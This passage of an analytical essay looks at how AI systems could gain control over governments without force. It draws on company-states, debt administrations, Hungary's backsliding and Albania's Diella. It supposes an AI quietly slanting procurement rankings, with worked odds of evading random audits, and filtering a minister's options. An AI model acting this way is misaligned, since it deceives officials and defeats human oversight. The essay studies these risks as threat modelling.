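If shutting down the firms puts 5 percent of output at stake, a 1 in 100 chance of disaster is enough to justify it. At 70 percent, the government should shut them down only if it thinks disaster is more likely than not. The required probability rises mostly because the firms become harder to replace. If replacing them took one year in every case, the required probability at 70 percent of output would be only 7 percent.

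A shutdown might also fail, for instance because some of the firms moved abroad. If it had only a 50 percent chance of preventing the disaster, the probability of disaster needed to justify it would double. In the 70 percent case, that probability would rise from 56 to 112 percent, which is impossible. Even a government that was certain of disaster would then be right to leave the firms running, without any threat from them.

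The result depends heavily on L, the size of the loss from the disaster. Someone who thought permanently losing control of civilisation was as bad as losing a hundred years of output would divide the figures in the table by ten, and would shut down 70 percent of the economy if the risk were about 6 percent. A minister facing an election may use a much smaller L, because the recession would come within months and much of the loss from the disaster would fall on people not yet born. She would also have to estimate the risk, p, perhaps with the help of AI systems whose future depended on her estimate.

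A firm's share of output can be a misleading measure of how much an economy depends on it. Electricity makes up a small part of most economies, but a country that switched off its power stations would lose much more than the value of the electricity. AI systems that ran only the grid might therefore be harder to remove than systems that produced a third of all other output.

Governments could reduce the cost of a shutdown by preparing long before they needed one. If a country kept enough trained people and working equipment to replace the AI-run 70 percent in two years instead of eight, the required probability would fall from 56 percent to 14 percent. But somebody would have to pay those people to practise work that software did more cheaply. Individual firms would have little reason to do so, because they would lose business to competitors that kept no spare staff.

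## Companies and creditors that came to govern states

Economic dependence has sometimes let outsiders govern states. In several well-documented cases, a trading company or a group of creditors began with a contract and ended up collecting a country's taxes or replacing its government. An AI system with money but no army might be able to do something similar, so it matters whether these outsiders gained control without conquest and kept it without force. The record is mixed for the English East India Company, the creditors of the Ottoman Empire and Egypt, and the British officials who ran Newfoundland in the 1930s and 1940s.

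### The East India Company

Queen Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 and gave its merchants a monopoly on English trade with Asia. Phillips and Sharman (2020) call such firms "company-states" in *Company-states and the creation of the global international system*. The term comes from the historian Philip Stern, according to a review in Connections of their book *Outsourcing Empire*. Private investors owned these companies for profit, but the charters also allowed the companies to raise armies, make treaties, collect taxes and punish criminals.

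For more than a century the Company was too weak to conquer much of India. The Mughal emperor ruled about 100 million people and commanded hundreds of thousands of cavalry, so the Company traded with his permission. In 1717, after a two-year embassy, the emperor Farrukhsiyar let it trade duty-free in the rich province of Bengal for 3,000 rupees a year. By then the empire was breaking up. *An Economic History of India 1707–1857* describes how the governors of Bengal, Hyderabad and Awadh became independent rulers, while landlords and warlords rebelled elsewhere. The Company now had to deal with the nawab, or governor, of Bengal, who recognised the emperor but no longer took orders from him.

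Siraj ud-Daulah became nawab in 1756. He complained that the Company was fortifying its base at Calcutta without permission and that its employees were abusing their tax exemption. In June he captured the town. The Company sent soldiers from Madras under Robert Clive, and they retook it in January 1757 with the help of Royal Navy ships.

The nawab also had enemies at his own court, including the Jagat Seths, a family of bankers who lent to the government and handled much of its tax revenue, and Mir Jafar, a senior commander. They and the Company's agents agreed to make Mir Jafar nawab, though historians still argue about who took the lead. At Plassey on 23 June, Clive had about 3,000 men, most of them Indian, and the nawab had perhaps 50,000. But Mir Jafar and other commanders kept most of the nawab's army out of the fighting, and about twenty of Clive's men died. Mir Jafar became nawab and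 rewarded his allies with enormous sums, including £234,000 for Clive.

Bankers and courtiers therefore did much to bring down the nawab at Plassey, as La Boétie and Hume would have expected once he had lost the loyalty of the people around him. The plotters still needed Clive's soldiers. The Company's wealth and connections allowed a small army to change the government of Bengal, but they probably would not have been enough without an army.

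Mir Jafar soon fell behind with his payments, and in 1760 the Company replaced him with his son-in-law, Mir Qasim, who gave it the revenue of three districts. Mir Qasim then tried to recover some independence. Local merchants paid duties and the Company's merchants did not, so he abolished the duties for everyone. This removed the Company's advantage, and by 1763 the two sides were at war. In October 1764, at Buxar, about 7,000 Company soldiers beat the much larger combined army of Mir Qasim, the Mughal emperor Shah Alam and the ruler of Awadh, in a far harder battle than Plassey.

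In August 1765 the defeated emperor appointed the Company *diwan*, or tax collector, of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, which had roughly 20 million inhabitants. In return the Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year. Formally, the emperor had given an old Mughal office to a new holder. The nawab stayed on his throne, and Indian officials kept collecting the taxes until 1772. Phillips and Sharman note that the Company still presented itself as the emperor's loyal vassal. Adam Smith called the combination of merchant and ruler a "strange absurdity" (quoted in Stern's *The Company-State*, according to book excerptise's notes on the book).

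The Company extended its power over other Indian states mainly through protection treaties. A prince who feared his neighbours would accept a force of Company troops, pay for it, and give up the right to make alliances of his own. The payment was fixed, but his tax income varied with the harvest. When he could not pay, the Company took some of his land, which left him with less income and more dependent on its soldiers. Hyderabad accepted such a force in 1798 and in 1800 gave up territory to pay for it. Awadh gave up about half its territory in 1801, and the Company annexed the rest in 1856.

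These treaties show how leverage can grow, because the soldiers protecting the prince worked for his creditor. But the Company was selling military protection, so a prince who wanted to cancel the contract had to consider what its soldiers would do.

Phillips and Sharman argue that company-states could run trading posts at a profit but struggled to pay for ruling large populations and fighting wars on land. The East India Company's wars against Mysore and the Marathas, two powerful Indian states, were ruinously expensive. Its rule in Bengal also caused scandal in Britain, above all after the famine of 1770, which killed millions. Parliament gradually took away its monopolies and put it under government supervision. By 1857 the Company had more than 200,000 Indian soldiers and ruled about a fifth of the world's people. Most of its Bengal army mutinied that year. British troops helped to put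 down the revolt, and in 1858 the Crown took over the government of India.

### The creditors of the Ottoman Empire

Unlike the Company, which used its own army, the Ottoman Empire's creditors had none. The empire took out its first foreign loans in 1854 and 1855, during the Crimean War, and borrowed again every year from 1869 to 1874. After a world financial crisis and poor harvests, it stopped paying part of the interest in October 1875 and defaulted completely in 1876. According to a lawyer who spoke for the bondholders, it owed foreigners £214.5 million, almost ten times its annual revenue of £21.7 million.

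British investors met in a London hotel that October to demand help from their government. The Foreign Secretary, Lord Derby, turned them away, citing an "invariable rule" that private loans to foreign states did not merit government protection (Stolz, 2021, *'Impossible to provide an accurate estimate'*). But in 1878, at the Congress of Berlin, the European powers agreed for the first time to negotiate with the Ottoman government on the bondholders' behalf.

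Stolz attributes part of this change to information. The Corporation of Foreign Bondholders, which investors had founded in 1868, built a large library on foreign loans, published statistics and employed a paid staff. It argued that the British government should act because the default was uniquely large and British subjects held so much of the debt. Experts, including some of the Corporation's own members, admitted that nobody could calculate either amount exactly. Each way of counting favoured some investors over others, and the Corporation was well placed to choose which one to use. Stolz doesn't claim that this explains the whole change. The empire had also just lost a war with Russia, and the European powers had long competed to direct its reforms.

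An AI system that kept a government's accounts might have a similar advantage. It would not need to falsify anything if it could choose between several defensible estimates, and its opponents would have to get their figures from the same system.

In December 1881 the Ottoman government issued the Decree of Muharrem, which cut its debt by roughly half and created the Ottoman Public Debt Administration. Delegates of the creditors, mostly Europeans, sat on its council. The Administration had full authority to collect certain taxes, including those on salt, tobacco, spirits and stamps, and to send the money straight to the bondholders' banks. These taxes made up about a quarter of state revenue. Most of the staff were Ottoman subjects, and at its largest the Administration employed around 9,000 people, more than the empire's finance ministry.

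Many historians used to describe this as economic imperialism, but recent work gives the Ottoman government a more active part. Tunçer (2015) points out that the empire, unlike Egypt, never lost its political sovereignty and chose to cooperate with its creditors. *Leveraging Foreign Control*, a chapter on the same institution, argues that foreign control helped the government contain powerful local figures and gave it access to cheap foreign capital. Şen, in *The Institutional History of the Ottoman Public Debt Administration (1881–1914)*, treats the Administration as shaped by Ottoman officials along with bondholders and foreign governments.

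The creditors didn't always side with other foreigners either. Old treaties limited the customs duties that the empire could charge European merchants. Birdal, in *The Political Economy of Ottoman Public Debt*, quotes Adam Block, who represented British and Belgian bondholders, complaining that these treaties deprived the state of a legitimate source of money. Bondholders wanted the state to have enough income to pay its debts, so their interests sometimes matched the sultan's. About twenty years after the decree, the empire and its creditors revised its terms, which *French Foreign Policy and Financial Institutions in the Process of the Consolidation* (2024) describes as an Ottoman attempt to reduce both the debt and the financial pressure.

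No foreign army invaded to create the Administration or keep it open, but collecting taxes still took some force. *The administration of Ottoman Public debt* studies how Ottoman taxpayers evaded the Administration and how it struggled against smugglers. The worst violence was over tobacco. From the 1880s a foreign-owned company, the Régie, held the tobacco monopoly and paid the Administration for it. Clashes between the company's armed guards and smugglers killed people on both sides.

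The European powers could also have sent ships at any time, and it is hard to know how much this influenced the sultan. It seems to have mattered, because in 1914, soon after the powers went to war with one another, the Ottoman government cancelled their merchants' treaty privileges, which it had wanted to do for decades. The Treaty of Lausanne (1923) left the Administration with no role in collecting Turkey's taxes, although Turkey went on repaying its share of the old debt until 1954.

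### Egypt

Egypt was formally part of the Ottoman Empire but governed itself under a hereditary ruler, the khedive. Khedive Ismail borrowed heavily for railways, canals and palaces, and by 1876 he owed around £90 million. He had already sold his shares in the Suez Canal to the British government for £4 million. In May 1876 he agreed to create the Caisse de la Dette Publique, a fund run by European commissioners that received taxes for the creditors. Later that year he accepted a British controller for the country's revenue and a French one for its spending.

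Foreign control then spread from the debt to the rest of the government. In 1878 Ismail had to accept a cabinet with a British finance minister and a French minister of public works. To save money, the cabinet put about 2,500 army officers on half pay, and angry officers attacked the prime minister and the British minister in the street. Ismail dismissed the Europeans in April 1879. The creditors' governments, Britain and France, then had him removed without military force. They pressed the sultan, his nominal overlord, who deposed him by telegram in June.

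The new khedive, Tewfik, was more cooperative, and a law of 1880 set aside about half of the state's revenue for the debt. But foreign control had given Egyptians a common grievance. In September 1881 Colonel Ahmed Urabi led soldiers to the khedive's palace and demanded a new government and a larger army. A newly elected assembly then asked to vote on the part of the budget that did not go to creditors. The European controllers opposed even this because they thought it would weaken their hold on the finances. In February 1882 Urabi became minister of war.

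Britain and France sent warships to Alexandria in May. After riots there killed dozens of Europeans and many more Egyptians, the British fleet bombarded the city's forts on 11 July without the French. British troops landed, beat Urabi's army at Tel el-Kebir on 13 September and took Cairo. Stolz writes that the commissioners of the Caisse, whom the British and French governments had appointed, helped bring about the occupation. Historians disagree on how much the debt mattered compared with the Suez Canal, Britain's route to India. Without the canal, Britain might have been less willing to fight for its bondholders.

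Egypt kept its khedive, ministers and Ottoman flag after Britain occupied it in 1882. The British consul-general officially only advised the government, but ministers who refused his advice had to resign, and British soldiers remained in the country. Britain recognised Egypt as independent in 1922, with large exceptions, and the last British troops left the Suez Canal in 1956.

### How well foreign financial control worked

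Control of this kind worked for creditors. *Supersanctions and sovereign debt repayment* (Mitchener and Weidenmier, 2010) examines the harshest penalties that defaulting countries faced between 1870 and 1913, including gunboat diplomacy and foreign control of a government's finances, which it calls "fiscal house arrest". After such a penalty, countries managed their budgets better and spent no further time in default, and the estimated risk of default on their new loans fell sharply. *Resistance vs Cooperation* (Tunçer, 2015) finds that the Ottoman Empire, Egypt, Serbia and Greece all recovered their credit under international control.

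This is weaker evidence for control without force than it may seem. Mitchener and Weidenmier put military force and foreign financial control in the same category, and governments under financial control knew that force was possible. Cheaper borrowing also reflects what investors thought, and they may have been pleased with Egypt after 1882 because it was occupied. The Ottoman case is better evidence, since the state kept its own army and had its own reasons to cooperate. So it seems likely that an outsider can run part of a state peacefully when the state's rulers gain from the arrangement, but much less likely once they want the outsider gone.

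### Newfoundland

Newfoundland's elected politicians voted to hand over power. In the early 1930s the island, now part of Canada, was a self-governing British dominion with under 300,000 people. It had borrowed to build a railway and to send soldiers to the First World War, and its debt approached $100 million. After the Depression ruined its fish exports, interest payments took more than 60 percent of government revenue. In April 1932 a crowd of thousands, angry about unemployment and corruption, attacked the legislature, and the prime minister barely escaped.

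His successor, Frederick Alderdice, won almost every seat that June. Late in the year he proposed to pay only part of the interest due. Britain did not want a dominion to default, so it and Canada lent his government the money, on condition that he accept a royal commission on the island's future. The commission, under Lord Amulree, reported in the autumn of 1933. It blamed the politicians and recommended that Newfoundland give up self-government until it could support itself. In return, Britain would guarantee its debt at a lower rate of interest.

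The legislature agreed within weeks. Alderdice had promised to consult the voters before any such change, but he held no election or referendum. From February 1934 a British governor and six commissioners, three from Britain and three from Newfoundland, made the laws and answered to London. The British commissioners ran finance, public utilities and natural resources.

Britain's leverage over Newfoundland was the next loan. Newfoundland could have refused Britain's terms, but it would probably have defaulted, and it had little money left for poor relief. Britain sent no soldiers to impose the Commission of Government. The Commission did need police, as any government does, and in 1935 it founded the Newfoundland Rangers, a rural force that also handed out relief.

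During the Second World War, American and Canadian military bases brought jobs, and the government's deficit became a surplus. Newfoundland even lent money to Britain. The financial reason for suspending democracy had disappeared, but Britain kept it suspended because it preferred to wait until the war was over. In 1946 Newfoundlanders elected a convention to discuss their future, and it voted against including union with Canada as a choice in a referendum. Britain put it on the ballot anyway. In July 1948, 52 percent voted for union, and Newfoundland joined Canada the following March.

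Control therefore ended peacefully and with a popular vote, but the outsider decided when to hold the vote and what was on the ballot. The legislature that had suspended itself never met again as the parliament of a self-governing country.

### The cases compared

| | East India Company | Ottoman Debt Administration | Egypt | Newfoundland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How the outsider entered | Trade by Mughal permission | Default in 1875–76, then a negotiated decree in 1881 | Debt agreements in 1876 | Emergency loans in 1932–33 |
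| Main leverage | Money, allies at court and soldiers whom princes relied on | Access to credit and the support of the European powers | The same | The next loan |
| Who had troops | The Company, with British help | The sultan, though the powers could have intervened | The khedive, until his army turned against foreign control; then Britain | Britain, which did not send them |
| When the outsider or its backers used force | Repeatedly from 1757 | In clashes over smuggled tobacco | In 1882 | In ordinary policing only |
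| Years of control before foreign troops fought over it | None | About 33 | 6 | None fought in 15 years |
| State behind the outsider | Britain | Several European powers | Britain and France | Britain |
| How it ended | Mutiny in 1857, then Crown rule | World war and the Treaty of Lausanne | Financial control led to occupation, which ended in stages from 1922 to 1956 | Referendums in 1948, then union with Canada |

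In the Ottoman Empire, Egypt and Newfoundland, control began without an invasion on the creditors' behalf. The Ottoman decree followed a war lost to Russia, but Russia had fought it for other reasons. The East India Company entered Bengal without conquest but came to govern it through force. Its tax rights look like a contract, though it gained them the year after winning a battle.

The claim that control lasted without force has less support. On the strict reading of "without physical force", it is false in every case, as it would be for any government. On the proxy reading, which allows for force by human helpers, the Ottoman and Newfoundland arrangements fit reasonably well because they relied mostly on existing officials and local police. Egypt shows the risk of judging too early. An observer in 1880 could have cited it as a good example of peaceful control, but Britain bombarded Alexandria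 two years later.

In Bengal and Egypt, outsiders used force when people in the country tried to take power back, Mir Qasim by abolishing the duties and Urabi by seeking a say over the army and the budget. Nobody in Newfoundland made a comparable attempt, and the Ottoman government mostly bargained. When there is no conflict, therefore, the people who could have resisted may be content or may expect to lose, and we can't tell which from the peace alone.

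The outsiders also won in all four cases, so these cases are poor evidence of how often this kind of leverage succeeds. Most outsiders who had money and wanted to govern never did. Stolz notes that international control of a state's finances was rare in the nineteenth century, although defaults were common. Mexico's creditors formed a series of committees after its 1827 default but achieved little. Companies had a similar record. Phillips and Sharman describe failed Danish, French and Portuguese imitations of the English and Dutch companies, and late nineteenth-century attempts to revive the model in Africa and the Pacific, with results ranging "from the disappointing to the farcical".

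### What an AI system would share with these outsiders

Like the Company and the bondholders, an AI system could gain a great deal from people inside the state who wanted its help. The Jagat Seths wanted to be rid of a dangerous nawab, the sultan's government wanted cheap credit, and Alderdice wanted to avoid bankruptcy. AI systems might have more to offer such people. For example, a country that could not defend its own computer networks might pay an AI-run firm to do it. If the country fell behind on the fees, the firm could ask to run its tax system until the debt was recovered. This would closely resemble the protection treaties, except that the guards would be software. They could shut down the country's hospitals, but they could not stop a crowd from entering the firm's offices.

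An AI system would also start with some disadvantages. The Company had a royal charter and the bondholders had contracts that everyone recognised, but an AI system would have to act through a company or a government. That would give its opponents an obvious target, because a parliament can dissolve a company more easily than a khedive could dismiss controllers appointed by two great powers.

Staff would make the larger difference, though it is harder to say in whose favour. The Company's army was mostly Indian and the Debt Administration's staff mostly Ottoman, so both governed largely through local people, who could refuse. Controlling agents on the other side of the world was also one of the hardest problems for a company-state. Phillips and Sharman describe how the Hudson's Bay Company, which traded furs in Canada, searched its supply ships and intercepted its employees' private letters.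 AI systems could do much of the work of clerks and inspectors, quickly and from anywhere, and might steal less. But they couldn't yet replace the Company's soldiers or the Régie's guards, so they would still depend on people in the kinds of situations where Bengal and Egypt turned violent.

An AI system's most serious disadvantage is that it has no home government. Lord Derby's first answer to the bondholders shows what private creditors can expect without government support. An AI system might get round this as the bondholders did, by making its losses the concern of people whom a government already wants to protect. If millions of pensioners held shares in an AI-run utility and a poorer country tried to nationalise it, the pensioners' government might intervene even if nobody cared what the AI system wanted. The AI system could then have the use of a powerful state's army, but the state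 would have its own aims, as Britain did when it rescued the East India Company in 1857 and abolished its rule the following year.

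## Taking over institutions by lawful means

Two foreign governments backed the creditors who ran Egypt's finances. People inside a country can gain similar control without foreign help, through votes, appointments and contracts that the courts accept. Elected leaders have done this in many countries since 2000, and in South Africa a private family did something similar without winning an election. Much of the work is drafting laws, writing advice and deciding whom to appoint, which an AI system might do well.

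### Captured regulators and captured states

*Institutional capture* means steering an institution's decisions to serve an outsider's goals while leaving its legal form unchanged. A food safety agency is captured if its inspectors still visit factories and publish reports, but a meat company decides which faults they are allowed to find.

The economist George Stigler described the best-known kind of lawful takeover, *regulatory capture*, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they are under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. A rule that keeps out new competitors may be worth millions to each existing firm and cost each customer a few pennies, so the firms lobby for it and the customers never notice. One of his examples was the weight limits that American states set for trucks, which helped railways that were losing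 business to them. The theory is less good at explaining rules passed over industry opposition, such as many limits on pollution.

*Seize the State, Seize the Day* (2000), a World Bank paper by Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann, used the term *state capture* for firms in former communist countries paying officials to shape the rules. A firm that pays legislators to rewrite the customs code has captured part of the state, which goes further than bribing a customs officer to ignore the law.

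In *democratic backsliding*, an elected government weakens democracy step by step, mostly through legal acts. The political scientist Nancy Bermeo observed in *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) that classic coups and blatant election-day fraud had become rarer since the Cold War, while "executive aggrandizement" had become more common. In executive aggrandizement, elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, using parliaments, courts or referendums. Because they won an election, they can present each change as what voters wanted.

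Kim Lane Scheppele, a sociologist of law who has studied Hungary for decades, calls this "autocratic legalism" and coined the word "Frankenstate" for what it can produce. A leader might copy one rule from Germany, another from Britain and a third from France. Each rule works well enough in the country it came from, so a critic who examines them one by one will find little to object to, but together they leave nobody able to stop the leader.

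### Hungary after 2010

In April 2010 the Fidesz party, led by Viktor Orbán, won about 53 percent of the vote in Hungary. The electoral system favoured large parties, so this gave Fidesz 263 of the 386 seats, slightly more than two-thirds. Hungary's parliament had a single chamber, which could change any part of the constitution by a two-thirds vote, so Fidesz could rewrite it alone.

Fidesz started with the Constitutional Court, which could strike down its laws. Until then, a committee with one member from each party nominated the judges, so the government needed opposition support. Fidesz changed the committee to reflect each party's share of seats and could then choose judges alone. When the Court rejected a retroactive tax of 98 percent on severance payments that autumn, parliament removed most of its power to review laws on the budget and taxes. Parliament then enlarged the Court from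 11 judges to 15, and by 2013 Fidesz had chosen most of them.

The old constitution also required four-fifths of members to agree on how to draft a new one. Fidesz repealed that requirement with its two-thirds majority. Parliament adopted the new constitution in April 2011, after about a month of debate, with no referendum and with most of the opposition absent. The new constitution left many subjects to special laws that only another two-thirds majority could change, and Fidesz gave many of its appointees terms of nine or twelve years. A later government with an ordinary majority would have had to govern under those laws and with those appointees still in office.

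The government then turned to the ordinary courts. It lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62, which forced out roughly one in ten of them, including many of the most senior. A new office, run by the wife of a founding member of Fidesz, had a large say over who replaced them. The European Union's highest court ruled against the change in November 2012, but by then other judges held most of the senior posts. András Baka, the president of the Supreme Court, had criticised the reforms. Parliament reorganised his court under a new name and ended his term more than three years early. He later won his case at the European Court of Human Rights, but didn't get his job back.

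A new electoral law in December 2011 cut parliament to 199 seats and filled 106 of them from single-member districts whose boundaries Fidesz had drawn. It abolished the second round of voting, in which smaller parties could unite behind one candidate, and gave a bonus to parties that won districts by large margins. At the next election, in 2014, Fidesz's vote fell to about 45 percent, but it won 133 seats, exactly enough for a two-thirds majority.

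Fidesz took longer to gain control of the media. A council made up entirely of Fidesz nominees regulated broadcasting, the state gave its advertising to friendly outlets, and businessmen close to Orbán bought other outlets. In November 2018 several owners gave more than 400 outlets to a single foundation. The government declared the merger a matter of national strategic importance, which exempted it from review by the competition authority.

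The police did very little of this. Hungarians could demonstrate, travel and vote throughout, and the opposition could campaign, though with much less money and airtime. V-Dem, a research project that asks thousands of experts to rate democracy in each country, scores countries from 0 to 1 on its main index. According to its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), Hungary's score had fallen by 0.451 since 2009, more than that of any other country whose decline followed a stable period. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an "electoral autocracy" since 2018, meaning that it held multiparty elections but fell short on fairness and basic freedoms.

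### What happened when Orbán lost

Orbán's system lasted sixteen years and ended at an election. On 12 April 2026, Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, won 53.6 percent of the vote to Fidesz's 37.8 percent, according to RFE/RL's *Hungarian Opposition Leader Magyar Scores Landslide Win To Oust Orban*. PISM's *TISZA wins constitutional majority in Hungarian parliamentary elections* (2026) gives a record turnout of 79.5 percent on the preliminary count. Orbán congratulated Magyar surprisingly early that night, Michigan Public (2026) reports, though there had been some doubt about whether he would accept defeat.

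The preliminary count gave Tisza 138 of the 199 seats, five more than it needed to change the constitution. Cumhuriyet's *Macaristan Parlamentosu’ndan tarihi karar* (2026) reports a final total of 141. Fidesz had written electoral rules to enlarge its own majorities, and they enlarged Tisza's as well. With 125 seats, Tisza could still have formed a government, but it could not have changed the constitution or the special laws, and most of Orbán's appointees could have stayed.

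After taking office in May, the new government quickly suspended the news service of state television and radio and closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Orbán's opponents considered a tool for intimidating critics and independent journalists, according to AP's *Hungary's president signs a constitutional amendment ending his term* (2026). Magyar also asked President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz members had elected, to resign, but Sulyok refused. The presidency is largely ceremonial, though the president can send laws to the Constitutional Court.

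On 13 July Hungary's parliament voted 139 to 6 for the constitution's seventeenth amendment, which ended the president's term. Fidesz boycotted the vote. The amendment also restored the Constitutional Court's power to review budget laws, set up an anti-corruption office and limited members of parliament to twelve years in office, according to Lidovky.cz's *Maďarský prezident podepsal svůj konec ve funkci* (2026). It made the Court's judges retire at 70, which removed the Court's president, Péter Polt. The term limit will stop more than half of Fidesz's current members from standing again.

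Sulyok took all five days he had to sign. According to The Irish Times' *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment* (2026), he said he had no choice because he respected the letter of the law. Baka, who had lost his own post in much the same way in 2012, told the BBC that he fully supported the president's removal but opposed the term limit because it restricted whom people could vote for. Amnesty International criticised the removal for lacking proper legal safeguards, as ABC Color's *El Parlamento húngaro elegirá el martes al jefe del Estado* (2026) reports, and Orbán called it tyranny.

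Hungary shows that people can take back captured institutions without violence, even after sixteen years. But they may need the kind of advantages Magyar had, including a landslide victory, an opponent who conceded, and experienced judges, officials and journalists who remembered how the old institutions worked. Even so, Baka considers a regime designed to survive electoral defeat very hard to dismantle, and the government expects to need another two or three years to adopt a new constitution.

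### South Africa and the Guptas

Unlike Orbán, the Gupta family held no public office. Ajay, Atul and Rajesh Gupta moved from India to South Africa in the 1990s and built businesses in computers, mining and the media. They were friends of Jacob Zuma, who was president from 2009 to 2018, and business partners of his son Duduzane. A commission of inquiry led by the judge Raymond Zondo heard more than 300 witnesses and concluded in 2022 that the family had captured important parts of the state with Zuma's help. Zuma and the Guptas deny wrongdoing.

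The family's most valuable influence was over appointments. Themba Maseko, who ran the government's communications, testified that Zuma had phoned to ask him to help the family, and that Ajay Gupta had then asked him to send state advertising to its newspaper. Maseko refused and soon lost his post. Mcebisi Jonas, the deputy finance minister, testified that in October 2015 one of the brothers had offered him 600 million rand and the job of finance minister if he would cooperate. Jonas refused. The commission believed both men.

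Two months later Zuma dismissed the finance minister, Nhlanhla Nene, who had resisted several expensive projects. He appointed Des van Rooyen, a little-known member of parliament, who arrived at the Treasury with an adviser from a firm linked to the family. The currency fell sharply, business leaders and senior figures in Zuma's party protested, and Zuma replaced van Rooyen after four days.

The family did better at state-owned companies, where appointments attracted less attention. Once sympathetic directors and managers were in place, Transnet, which runs the railways, and Eskom, the electricity company, signed contracts that benefited the Guptas and their associates. The price of 1,064 locomotives for Transnet rose from about 39 billion rand to more than 54 billion. The commission traced around 57 billion rand of public spending tainted by state capture, nearly all of it from these two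 companies.

Most of the steps looked lawful. A president may choose his ministers, a minister may choose a board, and a board may buy locomotives. The crimes the commission described, such as bribery and fraud, lay in the reasons for those decisions and in what happened to the money. The Guptas also needed investigators to leave them alone, and the commission criticised police and prosecutors for doing so little while Zuma was in power.

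The brothers had steered the state for years without votes or soldiers of their own, but their influence depended on Zuma, and they couldn't choose the next president. Journalists published leaked emails from the family's businesses, the courts upheld an order for an inquiry, and in February 2018 Zuma's own party made him resign. By then the brothers had left for Dubai.

### How common backsliding is

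According to Nord and colleagues, 44 countries were becoming less democratic at the end of 2025, compared with 12 in 2005. The number peaked at 50 in 2021, but the 44 countries have a record 41 percent of the world's population. Media censorship, the most common tactic, had worsened in 32 of them, and repression of civil society groups had worsened in 30. About half the governments had undermined elections or weakened checks and balances.

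Of the 44 countries, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and 15 of those (54 percent) no longer are. The chance that a backsliding democracy will break down could be higher or lower than that. Eight of the 13 that are still democracies joined the list only this year or last, so they have had little time to break down. On the other hand, countries that recovered have left the list, including Brazil and Poland, which now count among the 18 that are becoming more democratic.

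Lawful methods are usually slow. In an article that Re: Russia discusses, V-Dem's Staffan Lindberg observes that today's movement away from democracy is slower and typically less violent than that of the twentieth century. The United States may be an exception. V-Dem's experts judged that its democracy declined as much in 2025 as a typical country's in the current movement did in about a decade, although its elections were largely unaffected. Only six countries have had a larger one-year fall since 2000, five of them after military coups.

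These numbers rest on expert judgement, and other experts might disagree, especially about a government they dislike. Our World in Data (2022) compares several measures of democracy and finds that the recent decline is substantial but also uncertain and limited. Even on a cautious reading, elected governments have often weakened the institutions meant to restrain them, and they have rarely used soldiers to do it.

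### Advising the people who hold office

An AI system cannot stand for election, and even where a government gives one a title, people still hold the legal power. But a system could influence an office by advising the person who holds it, doing the work that this person signs, or acting through a company or individual that already has lawful authority.

Advice is the easiest lawful route to imagine because it has already begun. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in 2025 that he regularly used ChatGPT and a French rival for a second opinion. Critics objected, but asking AI for a second opinion is far from giving it control. AI would have more influence over a minister who stopped seeking advice from anyone else.

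Suppose a finance minister has to close a budget gap and asks her AI system for options. The system considers twelve and presents the three it rates highest, none of which taxes data centres. She compares the three carefully and chooses one the system didn't rank first. She has made a real choice, but the system decided which options she saw, a kind of influence that Lukes would call the second dimension of power. It could do this without lying to her, and even without intending anything, if it had learned from its training to undervalue such taxes.

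Civil servants have always been able to influence ministers through the advice they give, but they also disagree with one another, leak to newspapers and remember what the last government tried. If one AI model advised every ministry, any slant in its advice would appear in all of them, and a minister who asked a colleague to check her advice might get the same advice again.

Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that one of the dangers that worry him is a version of this in which AI systems become so much a part of society that people rely on them without understanding what they do, and the models "kind of accidentally take over the world" (The Washington Times, 2025). Nobody in this scenario needs to be malicious. But an unintended slant would probably not point in one direction for long, and different systems would have different slants, so accidental influence is more likely to confuse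 a government than to put it under anyone's control.

### Doing the work that a human signs

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made a chatbot called Diella a minister. It had been helping people use a public services website since that January. IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet* (2025) reported that Diella would oversee all state purchases of goods and services, an area with a long history of corruption in Albania. Parliament watched a video in which an avatar in traditional dress promised decisions free from favouritism and bribery.

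A year later Diella had not taken over any of this. In September 2026 the head of Albania's procurement agency told Balkan reporters that the project was still in development and that officials had only just finished the technical specifications (ABC Color, *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo*, 2026). One digital expert in Tirana called Diella an ordinary electronic service with a human face and a name. The government had not named anyone as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the opposition had taken the question to the Constitutional Court.

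The people behind the software have been the more immediate problem. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at the agency that built and runs Diella of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) notes that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders, and there is no sign that anyone misused the system. But if Diella had been choosing the winners of tenders, the accused officials would have been maintaining it.

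Rama has also presented a less ambitious plan. Technology would support every stage of procurement, but people would make the decisions, according to the Media and Information Agency's government page *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, and Diella would manage a virtual file on each business, as Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports. This plan is much more sensible than an AI minister, but it is also closer to how an AI system could gain influence over an office, because an official with a hundred files to sign will mostly rely on the risk score.

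How much the signature protects the public depends on how often the official checks. Imagine that an AI system ranks the bids for 1,000 contracts a year and slants 20 of the rankings towards one company. Officials redo 5 percent of the rankings, chosen at random, and when they redo a slanted one they have a 50 percent chance of noticing the problem. Each slanted ranking then has a 2.5 percent chance of exposure, and the chance that nobody notices any of the 20 is

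(1 − 0.025)²⁰ ≈ 60 percent.

If officials redid 30 percent of the rankings, that chance would fall to (1 − 0.15)²⁰, or about 4 percent. But they would have to redo 300 rankings a year by hand, and the government probably bought the system to avoid that expense. Officials who noticed one odd ranking might also take it for an ordinary mistake.

Governments have already let software make decisions that nobody checked properly. From 2015 Australia used an automated scheme called Robodebt to calculate whether people on welfare owed money to the state. It spread each person's annual income evenly over the year, so people with irregular work appeared to have earned money in weeks when they had none. Officials demanded repayment from more than 400,000 people before the government accepted in 2019 that the method was unlawful. The software was simple and had no aims. Ministers and senior officials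 kept it running for years because it saved money and stopping it would have been embarrassing, until court cases forced them to end it.

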